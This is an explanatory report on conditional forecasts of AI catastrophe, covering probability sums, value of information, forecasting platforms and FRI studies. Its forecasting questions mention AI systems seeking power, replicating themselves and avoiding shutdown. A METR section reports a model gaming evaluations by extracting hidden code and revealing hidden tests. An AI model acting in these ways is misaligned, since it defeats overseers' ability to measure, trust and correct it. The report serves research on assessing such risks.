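# Conditional forecasts of AI catastrophe given evaluation results and incidents

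## What a conditional forecast of AI risk is and where such forecasts are made

A conditional forecast is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. Forecasters of AI risk use these estimates to connect a catastrophe that may be decades away or never happen with something people could observe much sooner, such as an alarming test result or an accident involving an AI system. The estimates come from websites that collect probabilities from the public, from betting markets and from surveys of experts. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate probabilities, so the estimates are opinions, and their value depends heavily on who gives them and how carefully the question is worded.

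Interest in such forecasts arises because evaluation scores alone don't show how likely a catastrophe is. AI developers and government institutes run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or is inclined to do, and publish the scores. Suppose a model breaks into 30% of the simulated company networks in a test. It may do worse against real networks, whose owners actively defend them, or better, given more time and better tools. People with bad intentions may or may not get hold of it. The score can also change what happens next, since an alarmed government may restrict the model. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies forecasting methods and runs a standing panel of AI experts. In the survey behind its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), some participants expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.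 An alarming score might therefore go with more danger, because the model is capable, or with less, because people react.

A forecaster making a conditional forecast still weighs all of these steps together, then gives one probability of catastrophe if the test result occurs and another if it doesn't. The difference between the two probabilities measures how much the forecaster thinks the result matters.

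### Two branches and the sum that joins them

The distant outcome is the ultimate question, U, and the nearer event is the condition, C. "Not-C" means that C did not happen by its deadline. C is an evaluation event if it is defined by a published test result or by a developer's or institute's finding about a model. It is an incident event if it is defined by something an AI system did in the world or by harm the system caused. A conditional pair consists of two questions, the probability of U given C and the probability of U given not-C. Each question is called a branch.

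One pair will serve as the worked example from here on. All its numbers are invented and are not estimates.

- U: AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2050.
- C: a stated evaluation finding about an AI model appears by the end of 2027.
- P(C) = 20%
- P(U given C) = 15%
- P(U given not-C) = 2.5%

The law of total probability fixes the overall chance of U. Each branch counts in proportion to how likely it is to come true:

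P(U) = P(C) × P(U given C) + P(not-C) × P(U given not-C) = 0.20 × 0.15 + 0.80 × 0.025 = 0.03 + 0.02 = 5%

The forecast can be pictured as a thousand possible futures. The finding appears in 200 of them, and 30 of those end in catastrophe. Of the 800 without the finding, 20 end in catastrophe. That makes 50 catastrophes in total, 20 of them with no finding beforehand. If 2027 passed without the finding, this forecaster's estimate would therefore halve, from 5% to 2.5%.

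The same sum limits which forecasts are consistent. The current 5% estimate has a 20% chance of rising by 10 percentage points and an 80% chance of falling by 2.5, so the expected change is zero. A forecaster who expects the news, on average, to raise the estimate should have raised it already. The probability of both C and U also cannot exceed P(U), so P(U given C) can be at most P(U) divided by P(C), which is 25% here. A forecaster who puts P(U) at 5%, P(C) at 20% and P(U given C) at 40% has made an arithmetic mistake.

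Within those limits, people whose separate forecasts match can still disagree a lot about how the two events are related. A second forecaster might also put C at 20% and U at 5%, but think the finding irrelevant and write 5% on both branches. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), which announced the format on the forecasting website, gave as a reason for using pairs that they reveal these disagreements so that people can discuss and score them. In its example, users put a 56% chance on the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, falling below $1 trillion if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and 44% if it did not.

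C may cause U, or a third factor may make both more likely, and neither number in a pair is a claim about which is true. In the invented pair, the finding itself causes no deaths, but the 15% is high because, if a model produces that finding by 2027, other things are probably true as well, such as faster progress than expected.

A conditional question is much less informative without a matching question about what happens if the condition is not met. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) is one such unpaired question on Metaculus. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. By October 2025, the median forecast from 142 users was 2%. Without a figure for a world where AGI has not arrived, it is hard to tell how much of that 2% has to do with AGI.

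FRI's 2026 survey comes closer to a pair, although its conditions were broad scenarios rather than datable events. Its outcome, which resembles U, is that AI causes a catastrophe and over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert put the probability of this by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if progress by 2030 is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Many futures lie between these scenarios, so the two figures can't be combined into an overall probability as the branches of a true pair can. Compared with these figures, the invented 15% is on the high side, but it is used because it makes the arithmetic easy.

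### Getting a probability out of a price or a score

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on whether something will happen. For example, a contract might sell for 20 cents and pay $1 if C happens by the end of 2027 and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks C has a 30% chance values the contract at 30 cents, and so buys it. Buying pushes the price up, and traders who think C is less likely than the price implies push it down by selling. Observers therefore read a price of 20 cents as a probability of 20%. This is only approximate, because fees, sparse trading and a long wait for the payout can all keep the price from matching what traders believe.

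Other platforms have no price. Forecasters enter a probability, and the platform scores it once the outcome is known. Some scoring formulas reward forecasters for reporting something other than what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six, which has a probability of about 17%. If the score is the probability given to the actual outcome, forecasters who report 17% average 0.72, while those who report 5% average 0.80. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect the best score when they report what they believe. One such rule is the logarithmic rule, which takes the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and on the same die, reporting 17% averages −0.45, compared with −0.54 for 5% and −0.50 for 30%.

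### The platforms

Metaculus is the main site that scores users' forecasts without having them stake money. Any registered user can propose a question, and moderators select and edit the proposals. The headline figure is the median of users' forecasts, with recent ones weighted more heavily. Tournaments pay cash prizes to accurate forecasters, while a "question series", a looser grouping around a theme, has a leaderboard but no prize pool.

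Conditional pairs have been a standard question type on Metaculus since February 2023. Metaculus calls C the parent and U the child. When the parent resolves, the site annuls the branch that did not come true and later scores the other like an ordinary question. The parent has to be a yes-or-no question. The child originally had to be one too, but Metaculus later allowed child questions with answers on a continuous scale. Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), a tournament made up only of conditionals, ran 50 questions between October 2023 and December 2024.

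Manifold is a market where users bet mana, a play currency that they cannot convert to cash. Any user can open a market on any topic. Prices work as in the 20-cent example, except that users bet for reputation and the pleasure of winning instead of profit. Manifold also hosts conditional questions, and users can put several conditions into one market as separate answers, each with its own probability.

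Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets that take real money. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a blog column on forecasting, reported in January 2026 that prediction markets had grown from millions to billions of dollars in monthly volume. Sports accounted for 81% of Kalshi's volume and 37% of Polymarket's. Some news questions also attract large sums. Several thousand people had bet $6 million on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power by the end of that month. The column was more critical of the choice of questions. Its list of what people most need forecasts about included whether AI will be misaligned, meaning that it will pursue goals its makers did not intend. Some items on the list are too long-range for these exchanges, some are conditional, and some are hard to resolve. With so much money in sports betting, the exchanges have little reason to work on any of those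 problems.

Regulation probably adds to the neglect. According to the column, American regulators tolerate sports betting but dislike markets that might seem insensitive, such as bets on wars. They would presumably dislike a contract on the death of a tenth of humanity even more, so Metaculus and Manifold are the obvious places for a conditional pair on AI catastrophe. Running a pair with real money would first require checking whether the exchange's current rules allow a contract that returns the stakes when the condition fails.

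### FRI's public series on AI extinction

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series that FRI posted in August 2024, is the main public attempt to link AI extinction to nearer events. It grew out of an FRI study of which events would most change forecasters' minds. The stated total is ten questions, but the page describes nine: one ultimate question, four indicators (called conditions in this report) and four conditional pairs that join each indicator to the ultimate question. The series closes in 2100.

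The Metaculus user lbiii (2024) posted the ultimate question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. At the end of October 2025, the median forecast was 2%, from 76 forecasters. That median masks wide disagreement. In January 2025, when 44 people had answered, Metaculus showed a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%, which means the upper half of the forecasters must have averaged about 37% or more. Many people saw almost no risk and a sizeable minority saw a great deal, so the 1% median did not reflect a consensus.

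A population below 5,000 is also a far stricter test than the 10% death toll in the invented pair. Metaculus has older, more active questions with thresholds closer to 10%. Alongside a question by the user jzima (2017), the site listed a 35% chance, from 413 forecasters, that the human population will fall by at least 10% within some five-year period by 2100. Another 433 gave a 27% chance that AI would be to blame if a global catastrophe occurs. Multiplying the two gives a little over 9%. This figure is rough, because different people answered the two questions and the product of two medians need not equal the median forecast for both events. Still, it suggests that much of the harm Metaculus users fear from AI falls well short of extinction.

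The four indicators are a mixed bag:

- Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?* is about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of ordinary civic life. In the summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, it would be enough for AI systems in one country to keep at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or to restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. Sixteen forecasters gave it 7.9% in January 2025.
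- Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting* power-seeking behavior requires developers to attempt to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost above $5 million, after it has done something like take over financial accounts, manipulate people or spread copies of itself. In October 2024, 12 forecasters put this at 70%.
- Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people, will the* (2024) policy response be insufficient? Here the forecast went from 69% in February 2025, with 22 forecasters, to 80% that October, with 34.
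- The last indicator is whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI systems, doubles every two years between 2023 and 2030.

These crowds are so small that a dozen new forecasters can move a median by ten points even when nothing has happened in the world. The rise from 69% to 80% may only reflect new forecasters joining.

The policy indicator's 80% is the chance that governments respond badly if a disaster kills a million people, not the chance of the disaster itself. On Manifold, which hosts a copy of the series as a single market, the opposite branch is a world where "there is an AI catastrophe" and the response is adequate. Both branches therefore assume a catastrophe, and weighting their extinction risks by 80% and 20% gives the risk of extinction only for futures in which one occurs.

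The ceiling from the invented example limits what any of the pairs can show. Consider a forecaster who holds the medians above, with extinction at 2% and administrative disempowerment at 7.9%. If disempowerment happened, that forecaster's estimate of extinction could rise to at most about 25%. The power-seeking indicator, at 70% likely, could raise the estimate to at most 2.9%, because a forecaster who already expects an event has already counted most of what it would mean. The indicator's absence could change the estimate more. If 2050 came and no developer had needed to shut such a system down, the estimate could in principle fall to zero, or rise as high as 6.7% if the forecaster concluded that dangerous systems had gone unnoticed.

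## Choosing the event to condition on

A condition C is worth forecasting if finding out whether it happened would change the estimate of U. Many AI milestones fail this test because they have little to do with catastrophe, or because they are so likely or unlikely that the outcome is easy to predict. P(U) and P(C) limit how far the estimate could move, but a forecaster choosing between events also needs to know how far it probably will. The value of information (VOI) measures this as the amount by which the forecaster expects their uncertainty about U to fall once they learn whether C happened.

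### Calculating the value of information

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, counted in bits. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit when its probability is 50%, and the entropy shrinks to zero as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. For a probability x:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

VOI is the entropy of U today minus the average entropy once the outcome of C is known, with each branch weighted by its probability:

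VOI = H(p) − qH(p1) − (1 − q)H(p0)

Here q is P(C), p is P(U), p1 is P(U given C) and p0 is P(U given not-C). In the invented pair these are 20%, 5%, 15% and 2.5%, so:

VOI = 0.2864 − 0.20 × 0.6098 − 0.80 × 0.1687 = 0.0295 bits

That is about 10% of the 0.2864 bits of uncertainty the forecaster started with. If the finding appears, the forecaster becomes less sure about U, because 15% is closer to an even chance than 5% is. VOI is still positive because the finding is four times as likely to be absent as to appear, and its absence lowers the estimate to 2.5%.

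A second way of doing the sum shows where the information comes from. The size of a change from an old probability p to a new one p′ is:

p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))

This quantity is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is 0.1013 bits if the finding appears and 0.0115 bits if it doesn't. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives 0.0203 + 0.0092, which is 0.0295 again. Nearly a third of the expected information comes from the case in which the finding doesn't appear.

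Suppose the same forecaster considers a much more shocking event, such as an AI system taking control of a nuclear arsenal by the end of 2027. They give it a 0.1% chance, and it would raise their estimate of U from 5% to 90%. The VOI is only 0.0034 bits, or 1.2% of their uncertainty, and it would be only 1.5% even if the event made catastrophe certain. The VOI is low because there is a 99.9% chance that the event doesn't happen, which would only lower their estimate to 4.9%.

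An unlikely event can still score well if the few futures in which it happens contain a large share of the total risk. The evaluation finding appears in 20% of the thousand imagined futures, and those futures contain 60% of the total risk (30 of the 50 catastrophes). The arsenal event happens in 0.1% of futures, which contain less than 2% of the risk. An equally rare event would score well if the forecaster thought half of all catastrophes began with it.

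The arsenal event can still be important, and a government might well want a plan for it. VOI is a way to decide which questions forecasters should spend time on.

### FRI's search for better conditions

From May 2022 to October 2023, FRI carried out the study behind the Metaculus series on AI extinction, and it released the study in August 2024. Its researchers suspected that some forecasting questions about AI were popular because they were interesting in themselves, and that experts could name events more informative about the long-run risk if asked in the right way.

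The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Twenty-one were specialists in AI or catastrophic risk, and three were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate, usually a series of increasingly alarming signs at three dates. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions. Its staff then turned the interviewees' rough ideas into 75 forecasting questions.

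Asking people to think carefully about all 75 questions would have taken far too long, so FRI filtered them first. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. Five FRI colleagues and collaborators who knew the views of worried experts ranked the questions on the experts' behalf, but they were poor guides to what the experts would choose. As a check, FRI had kept one question picked at random from those that both groups placed in their bottom half. It was about AI systems buying goods and services without human involvement, and the real experts later ranked it second among the questions resolving by 2030. The filter may well have removed other good questions.

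In the main survey, the same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of 13 questions, including two popular questions from forecasting platforms for comparison. Eleven experts who were worried about AI risk each answered three or six randomly selected questions, so no question got more than six expert answers. A follow-up survey of the superforecasters added eight more platform questions and two more from the interviews. This gave 13 interview questions to compare with 10 of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold.

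Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every platform question. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (p = .025, meaning that if the two sets were really equal, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in 40). Among later questions they were eleven times as informative, but the evidence for a real difference is weaker (p = .10). Platform questions about AI-made films and about language models playing chess scored 0.00%. The best platform question, on whether researchers would succeed in aligning superhuman AI, scored 0.28%. The top interview question, on whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would then fail to reduce the risk of a repeat, scored 6.34%.

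FRI expresses these scores as the percentage of a forecaster's uncertainty that the answer would remove. The invented finding scored 10% on this measure, higher than any condition in the study scored for the superforecasters as a group. Real conditions tend to remove much less uncertainty.

The comparison with platform questions was somewhat unfair, because FRI picked several of the interview questions for the high ratings these same superforecasters had given them in the filtering round, but picked the platform questions for their popularity. A fairer test would have filtered both sets the same way. The general result probably still holds, since the nine-to-one gap is large and nobody had tried to make the platform questions informative about extinction. But it is mostly evidence that looking for informative questions works better than not looking. It doesn't show that hour-long interviews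 are the most efficient way to look, and FRI's researchers expect that shorter interviews or language models could do much of the searching.

### How far the same events moved each group

Relative risk is P(U given C) divided by P(U), which is 3 in the invented pair. It measures how much an event would multiply a forecaster's estimate, but not how likely the event is. In FRI's two groups, the average starting estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was 0.25% for superforecasters and 16.8% for experts.

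The table gives the groups' averages for three of the interview questions, all about warning shots. A warning shot is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that could change what people believe or do about AI risk.

| Condition | Superforecasters: P(C) | Relative risk | Uncertainty removed | Experts: P(C) | Relative risk | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 37% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
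| Deceptive AI by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 0.98% | 66% | 1.1 | 0.85% |
| Power-seeking AI shut down by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 54% | 1.4 | 3.00% |

At first sight the superforecasters look far more responsive to evidence than the experts. That reading is mostly wrong, for two reasons.

The average multiplier of 13.4 comes from one superforecaster. This person gave administrative disempowerment a 0.5% chance but said it would raise their estimate of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven gave the event a higher probability and, on average, said it wouldn't change their estimates, so the average is one hundred plus seven ones, divided by eight. The same person accounts for most of the 3.55% average reduction in uncertainty, because the event would remove 25% of theirs. The average for the other seven is about 0.5%.

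This person's answer is also a real example of a very unlikely event with a high score. Half of their total extinction risk came from scenarios where an event they gave one chance in 200 occurred. FRI's researchers checked for a typing error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and concluded that the answer was probably sincere. They kept it, reasoning that one unusual opinion among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. That's a reasonable choice, but it makes 13.4 a poor guide to the view of a typical superforecaster.

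The other reason is that the ceiling on P(U given C) keeps down the ratios of the experts, who already thought these events fairly likely. Someone who gives deceptive AI a 66% chance can multiply their estimate of extinction by at most 1.5 if it happens. A high starting estimate also limits the ratio. Nobody at 16.8% can multiply that by 13, since the result would be above 100%. In percentage points, the experts moved more. Their ratio of 1.9 takes 16.8% to about 32%, while even a ratio of 13.4 takes 0.25% to only about 3.4%.

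Other rankings in the study are just as fragile. After correcting for the number of comparisons, FRI found no significant difference between any two questions in either group. But the nine-to-one result doesn't depend solely on the disempowerment question. Without it, the remaining interview questions resolving by 2030 still average about seven times the score of the platform questions.

When seven of the superforecasters were surveyed again in early 2024, their average estimate of extinction had risen to 0.94%, almost four times the earlier figure, because two of them had changed their minds. FRI asked this group about all sixteen combinations of four events: disempowerment, power-seeking, a million AI-caused deaths with a poor response, and experts judging that extinction-level pathogens could soon be made cheaply. The group's average estimate would be 10.7 times as high if all four happened,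 and would fall to 0.3 times its starting value if none did. A study that uses several conditions should also ask about their combinations. The events overlap, so a forecaster who has already seen one will usually learn less from the next, and adding up separate VOI scores would count some information twice.

The deadline also matters. The experts' average score was 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for those resolving later (p = .043). The superforecasters' scores differed little between the two groups of questions. A later deadline leaves more time for evidence about advanced AI to emerge, but an answer in 2070 is of little use to someone making decisions now.

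### An evaluator's finding as the condition

None of the three conditions in the table is a tester publishing an evaluation result, but FRI's other major study of this kind did include such a condition. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, it brought together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 skeptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. U was an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilization would not recover.

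The two sides hardly converged. The concerned group's median went from 25% to 20% and the skeptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. The skeptics had little to do with the concerned group's drop. Of the six people who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, since each side could summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics also put in a median of 80 hours and the concerned group 31.

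Participants then looked for "cruxes", conditions whose outcome would change their minds. Most had to resolve by 2030. One of the best was that ARC Evals or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophes. The table compares this evaluation event with three incident events from the same study. Probabilities of U are group medians, first if the condition happens and then if it doesn't.

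| Condition by 2030 | Concerned: P(C) | P(U) if C / if not | Uncertainty removed | Skeptics: P(C) | P(U) if C / if not | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds autonomous replication | 25% | 25% / 22.78% | 1.35% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% | 0.90% |
| Power-seeking AI shut down | 30% | 30% / 17.78% | 0.38% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | 0.04% |
| Warning shot | 17% | 32% / 22% | 0.41% | 3% | 0.25% / 0.10% | 0.01% |
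| Escalating warning shots | 9% | 37% / 23.33% | 0.18% | 0.2% | 0.32% / 0.10% | 0.00% |

The evaluator's finding would raise the skeptics' median tenfold, while two incidents with large and growing death tolls would raise it about threefold. Many skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments about what AI might do, and such a finding would be a demonstration instead. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if there were no such finding, because AI would have progressed for several more years without showing these abilities.

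The concerned group's row looks odd, however. Its median estimate of catastrophe is 25% with the finding and 22.78% without, which is hardly any difference, and yet the finding has the highest VOI in the table. A single person who held exactly those median views would have only about 0.05% of their uncertainty removed. The 1.35% is the median of the scores calculated separately for each person, so at least half the group must have expected to move a good deal more than the medians suggest, and some may have moved in opposite directions. With the shutdown question the error runs the other way. A person holding the group's median numbers would score about 1.7%, but the median individual score was 0.38%. Anyone running a conditional pair should therefore calculate VOI for each forecaster first and average afterwards. (FRI also worked out the "if not" figures from people's other answers instead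 of asking for them.)

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how far each condition would bring the two sides together. For every pair of one concerned participant and one skeptic, they compared how much the two disagreed about U at the time with how much they could expect to disagree once the condition had resolved. The evaluator's finding was the best condition in the study by this measure. For the median pair, it would narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of 5.35%.

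That is a small gain from the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks. It is small partly because 2030 is a long way from 2100, and partly because the skeptics start from such a low probability. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. Better conditions may also exist that nobody thought of. But the two groups seem to disagree mainly about what happens after 2030, including how quickly AI will surpass people and whether it would be able to kill everyone, and no test result from the next few years can settle much of that.

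Conditions scored higher when FRI picked the single most informative one for each participant instead of for a whole group. The median score for these was 5.29% among the concerned and 9.53% among the skeptics. But the conditions differed from person to person, and some were about opinions instead of events. One of the most informative questions for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would change their minds about AI risk, and for the concerned group it was whether respected alignment researchers would. Such questions score well because people trust their peers to notice important evidence, but they don't specify what that evidence would be.

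By this measure, several popular topics had no value to the median person in either group, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth by 2030 and whether governments would require testing before a model's release. The same was true of a demonstration that AI systems pursue resources and self-preservation as steps toward other goals, even though the concerned group gave it a 65% chance. So an alarming finding about a model isn't necessarily a good event to condition on.

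### Checking conditions against market prices

Both FRI studies measured how much people expected to change their minds. They did not measure whether people would actually do so, and with U set in 2100 there is no quick way to find out. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested the choice of conditions on shorter-term questions, where market prices show what happened. Its subjects were language models instead of people.

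The researchers took 293 yes-or-no questions that had already resolved on Polymarket, leaving out sports, cryptocurrency and weather. For each question, they picked a random 30-day window and gave eight models up to ten news articles published before the window began. Each model had to propose one condition that would resolve during the window and be informative about the market's question. Another model then searched the news to find whether and when the condition had come true. The researchers compared the market's average price over the 24 hours before that moment with its average over the 24 hours after.

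A market shows prices only for the outcome that happened, so the VOI of a single condition can't be calculated from them. If a suspect is arrested, for example, there is no price for the world in which the police found nobody. The researchers instead measured the size of each price change, using the same formula that gave 0.1013 and 0.0115 bits for the invented pair, and took the mean over all of a model's conditions. If prices are well-calibrated probabilities, large and small changes occur as often as those probabilities imply, so the mean estimates the average VOI.

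Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.016 bits, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.014 and GPT-5.4 at 0.013. Picking a moment at random would have scored 0.007, because prices are always moving a little. The other five models, which were older or weaker, scored between 0.009 and 0.012, and their results were not statistically distinguishable from random timing. Choosing the moment of the largest price change in hindsight would have scored 0.129, but no forecaster could expect to match that, since some of the largest moves are noise or complete surprises.

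Even the leading models, then, were only slightly better than chance at picking events that move a market. Vague questions were not the reason, since between 86% and 95% of the proposed conditions could be resolved, and unresolvable ones counted as zero. Scores correlated strongly with general ability across the eight models (0.90), so current models may well do better. The researchers left out the newest models because their training data might have included the outcomes.

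Dai and colleagues also noticed that two nearly identical conditions can differ greatly in value. In one market, traders bet on whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the condition that French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 proposed that a suspect would be arrested and charged. Police arrested two men on October 25, and the price moved by 0.135 bits. The charges followed four days later, when traders already expected them, and the price moved by 0.002 bits. The same could easily happen with an AI evaluation. If a developer publishes an alarming result in March and a government institute confirms it in June, a forecast conditioned on the confirmation will probably miss most of the change in opinion.

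Many of GPT-5.4's conditions that coincided with large price moves were about announcements or statements of intent, and these did little to help other models predict the final outcome. Conditions based on actions and firm commitments seem safer. In forecasts of AI catastrophe, this favors conditioning on a published test result over a company's statement that its next model might be dangerous.

The method can't be applied directly to AI catastrophe because there is no busy market with prices to compare before and after an evaluation result. Price changes can also have causes unrelated to the condition. Still, the results give reason to doubt how well anyone can guess which events will matter. At this stage, language models could usefully draft a long list of candidate conditions, and forecasters could then estimate the probabilities needed to calculate VOI for each one.

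### Evaluation events or incident events

FRI's results suggest that the choice of event depends partly on whose views it is meant to change. In the conditional trees study, superforecasters tended to update more on concrete harms, while experts tended to update more on what AI can do and whether it has been aligned. The experts' top question was whether there would still be no aligned AGI by 2070. Learning the answer would remove 14.7% of their uncertainty on average, compared with 0.37% for the superforecasters. The corresponding figures for whether machines would match human intelligence by 2040 were 4.19% and 0.14%.

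This pattern is weak evidence for a rule. All the superforecasters in the study were skeptical of AI risk and all the experts were worried about it, so we can't tell whether profession or prior opinion made the difference. The pattern also had exceptions. Administrative disempowerment, a concrete harm, had the highest average score of any 2030 question in both groups. The 2030 question that superforecasters most consistently found informative was about extinction-level pathogens, where the condition is a judgment by a panel of scientists and no one has yet been hurt.

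An evaluation event that describes dangerous behavior in concrete terms, as the METR question did, is probably the best starting point for a pair meant to inform both camps. That question ranked second among the skeptics and fifth among the concerned group's questions resolving by 2030, and no other question scored as well with both. The question writer can also choose how severe the evaluation finding must be, to aim for a condition that is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible. The death toll in an incident question can be adjusted in the same way, but incidents serious enough to change a skeptic's mind tend to be ones the skeptic considers very unlikely. The skeptics gave escalating warning shots a 0.2% chance, so that question had almost no value to them.

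Conditioning on an incident is most useful when the audience doubts that test results carry over to the real world. Someone who thinks that models misbehave only in artificial tests will learn little from another such test, however alarming the score. An incident pair can then run alongside the evaluation pair, provided the same forecasters also estimate the combinations of the two events. The direction of the incident's effect also needs checking, since a disaster could lower the forecast risk if it might prompt governments to act. The adversarial collaboration listed two questions on escalating warning shots, and the concerned group's median probability of catastrophe given those warning shots was 37% on one question and 17% on the other.

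Old VOI scores shouldn't be reused for any kind of event, because most of FRI's forecasts date from 2023 and the value of a condition changes with its probability. A finding that had a 25% chance then may be nearly certain now, or may already have been published, in which case its VOI is zero. A stricter version of the same finding could still be informative. Before anyone writes the full wording, a handful of forecasters can check this in an afternoon by estimating P(C) for each candidate and giving their forecasts conditional on C and on not-C.

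## Writing a question pair that can be resolved

The condition that did best in FRI's adversarial collaboration, an evaluator's finding of autonomous replication, is ambiguously worded. The AI system had to be able to avoid deactivation "in the wild", and Jacob Pfau, a researcher on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, was unsure what that required. A system might only need to rent servers from several cloud companies, so that if one copy was switched off, another could replace it. Or it might have to break into secured private computing clusters, which Pfau thought would be much harder. He suggested the ambiguity could explain up to a tenfold difference in people's probabilities, so it may account for part of the gap between the concerned group's 25% and the skeptics' 1%.

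Pfau also guessed that a third of AI questions on Metaculus, and two-thirds of those on Manifold, were ambiguous enough to shift his forecast by more than 10%. That is one user's impression, but such ambiguity is easy to find. Most questions about AI test scores don't specify whether a model may search the web, or make many attempts and submit the most common answer.

Resolution criteria are the written rules for deciding whether a question resolves Yes or No. A conditional pair needs them for both C and U. Mistakes in the criteria for C do more damage, because C determines which branch is scored.

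### The choices in an evaluation condition

Suppose C is that an AI system reaches a 50% time horizon of 20 hours, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours. METR estimates time horizons by giving models software tasks. In early February 2026, traders in Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* put a 53% chance on the best system exceeding 20 hours by the end of the year.

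| Choice | Loose wording | Tight wording |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | "A 20-hour time horizon, as measured by METR" | "METR's point estimate of the 50% time horizon, counting cheating attempts as failures" |
| Threshold | "About 20 hours" | "20.0 hours or more. If METR gives only a lower bound, the bound must be 20.0 or more" |
| Reporter | "Experts report that" | "METR publishes the figure, with the model's name, on its own website" |
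| Deadline | "By 2027" | "METR first publishes by December 31, 2027 (UTC), and the figure still stands on March 1, 2028" |
| Test retired or never run | No rule | "A new test counts if METR calls it the successor and has scored at least one model on both. With no qualifying figure, C resolves No" |
| Disputes | "I will use my judgment" | "Three people, named before opening and barred from betting, decide by majority and publish their reasons" |

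The wording of the measured quantity mattered in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating than it had from any other public model tested with the same software setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

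| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | "20 hours or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement, so a judge could also declare the result void. One evaluation of one model could therefore resolve the condition as No, Yes or void. The phrase "as measured by METR" would not remove the ambiguity, because all three figures are METR's.

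The obvious fix is to follow METR's standard method, but then C depends partly on how much cheating METR catches, and METR believes that the prompts and the exact task instructions also affect how often a model cheats. If C resolves No because a model cheated, that model isn't obviously safer than one that reached 20 hours without cheating. Someone who thinks cheating matters for catastrophe should ask about it in a separate question.

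Question writers also need to check the threshold against what the test can measure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, any threshold between 11.3 and 71 hours would have produced conflicting answers, while 8 hours would have produced a Yes every time. METR regards 270 hours as well beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member wondered whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down for work that would take several people weeks. A stricter condition could require the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 20 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would not have met it, whether METR discarded the cheating attempts or counted them as failures. A Yes would then be more convincing but less likely, so forecasters would have to estimate P(C) again.

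### When the reporter has a stake

C could instead be a developer's own finding. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework for dangerous capabilities. Reuters had reported on August 7 that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra would reach that level. If C were worded as "OpenAI finds that a model may be Critical", traders could argue about which date counted. A tighter version would be "OpenAI states in an official publication that a named model has reached Critical in cybersecurity, as its framework defined that level when this question opened".

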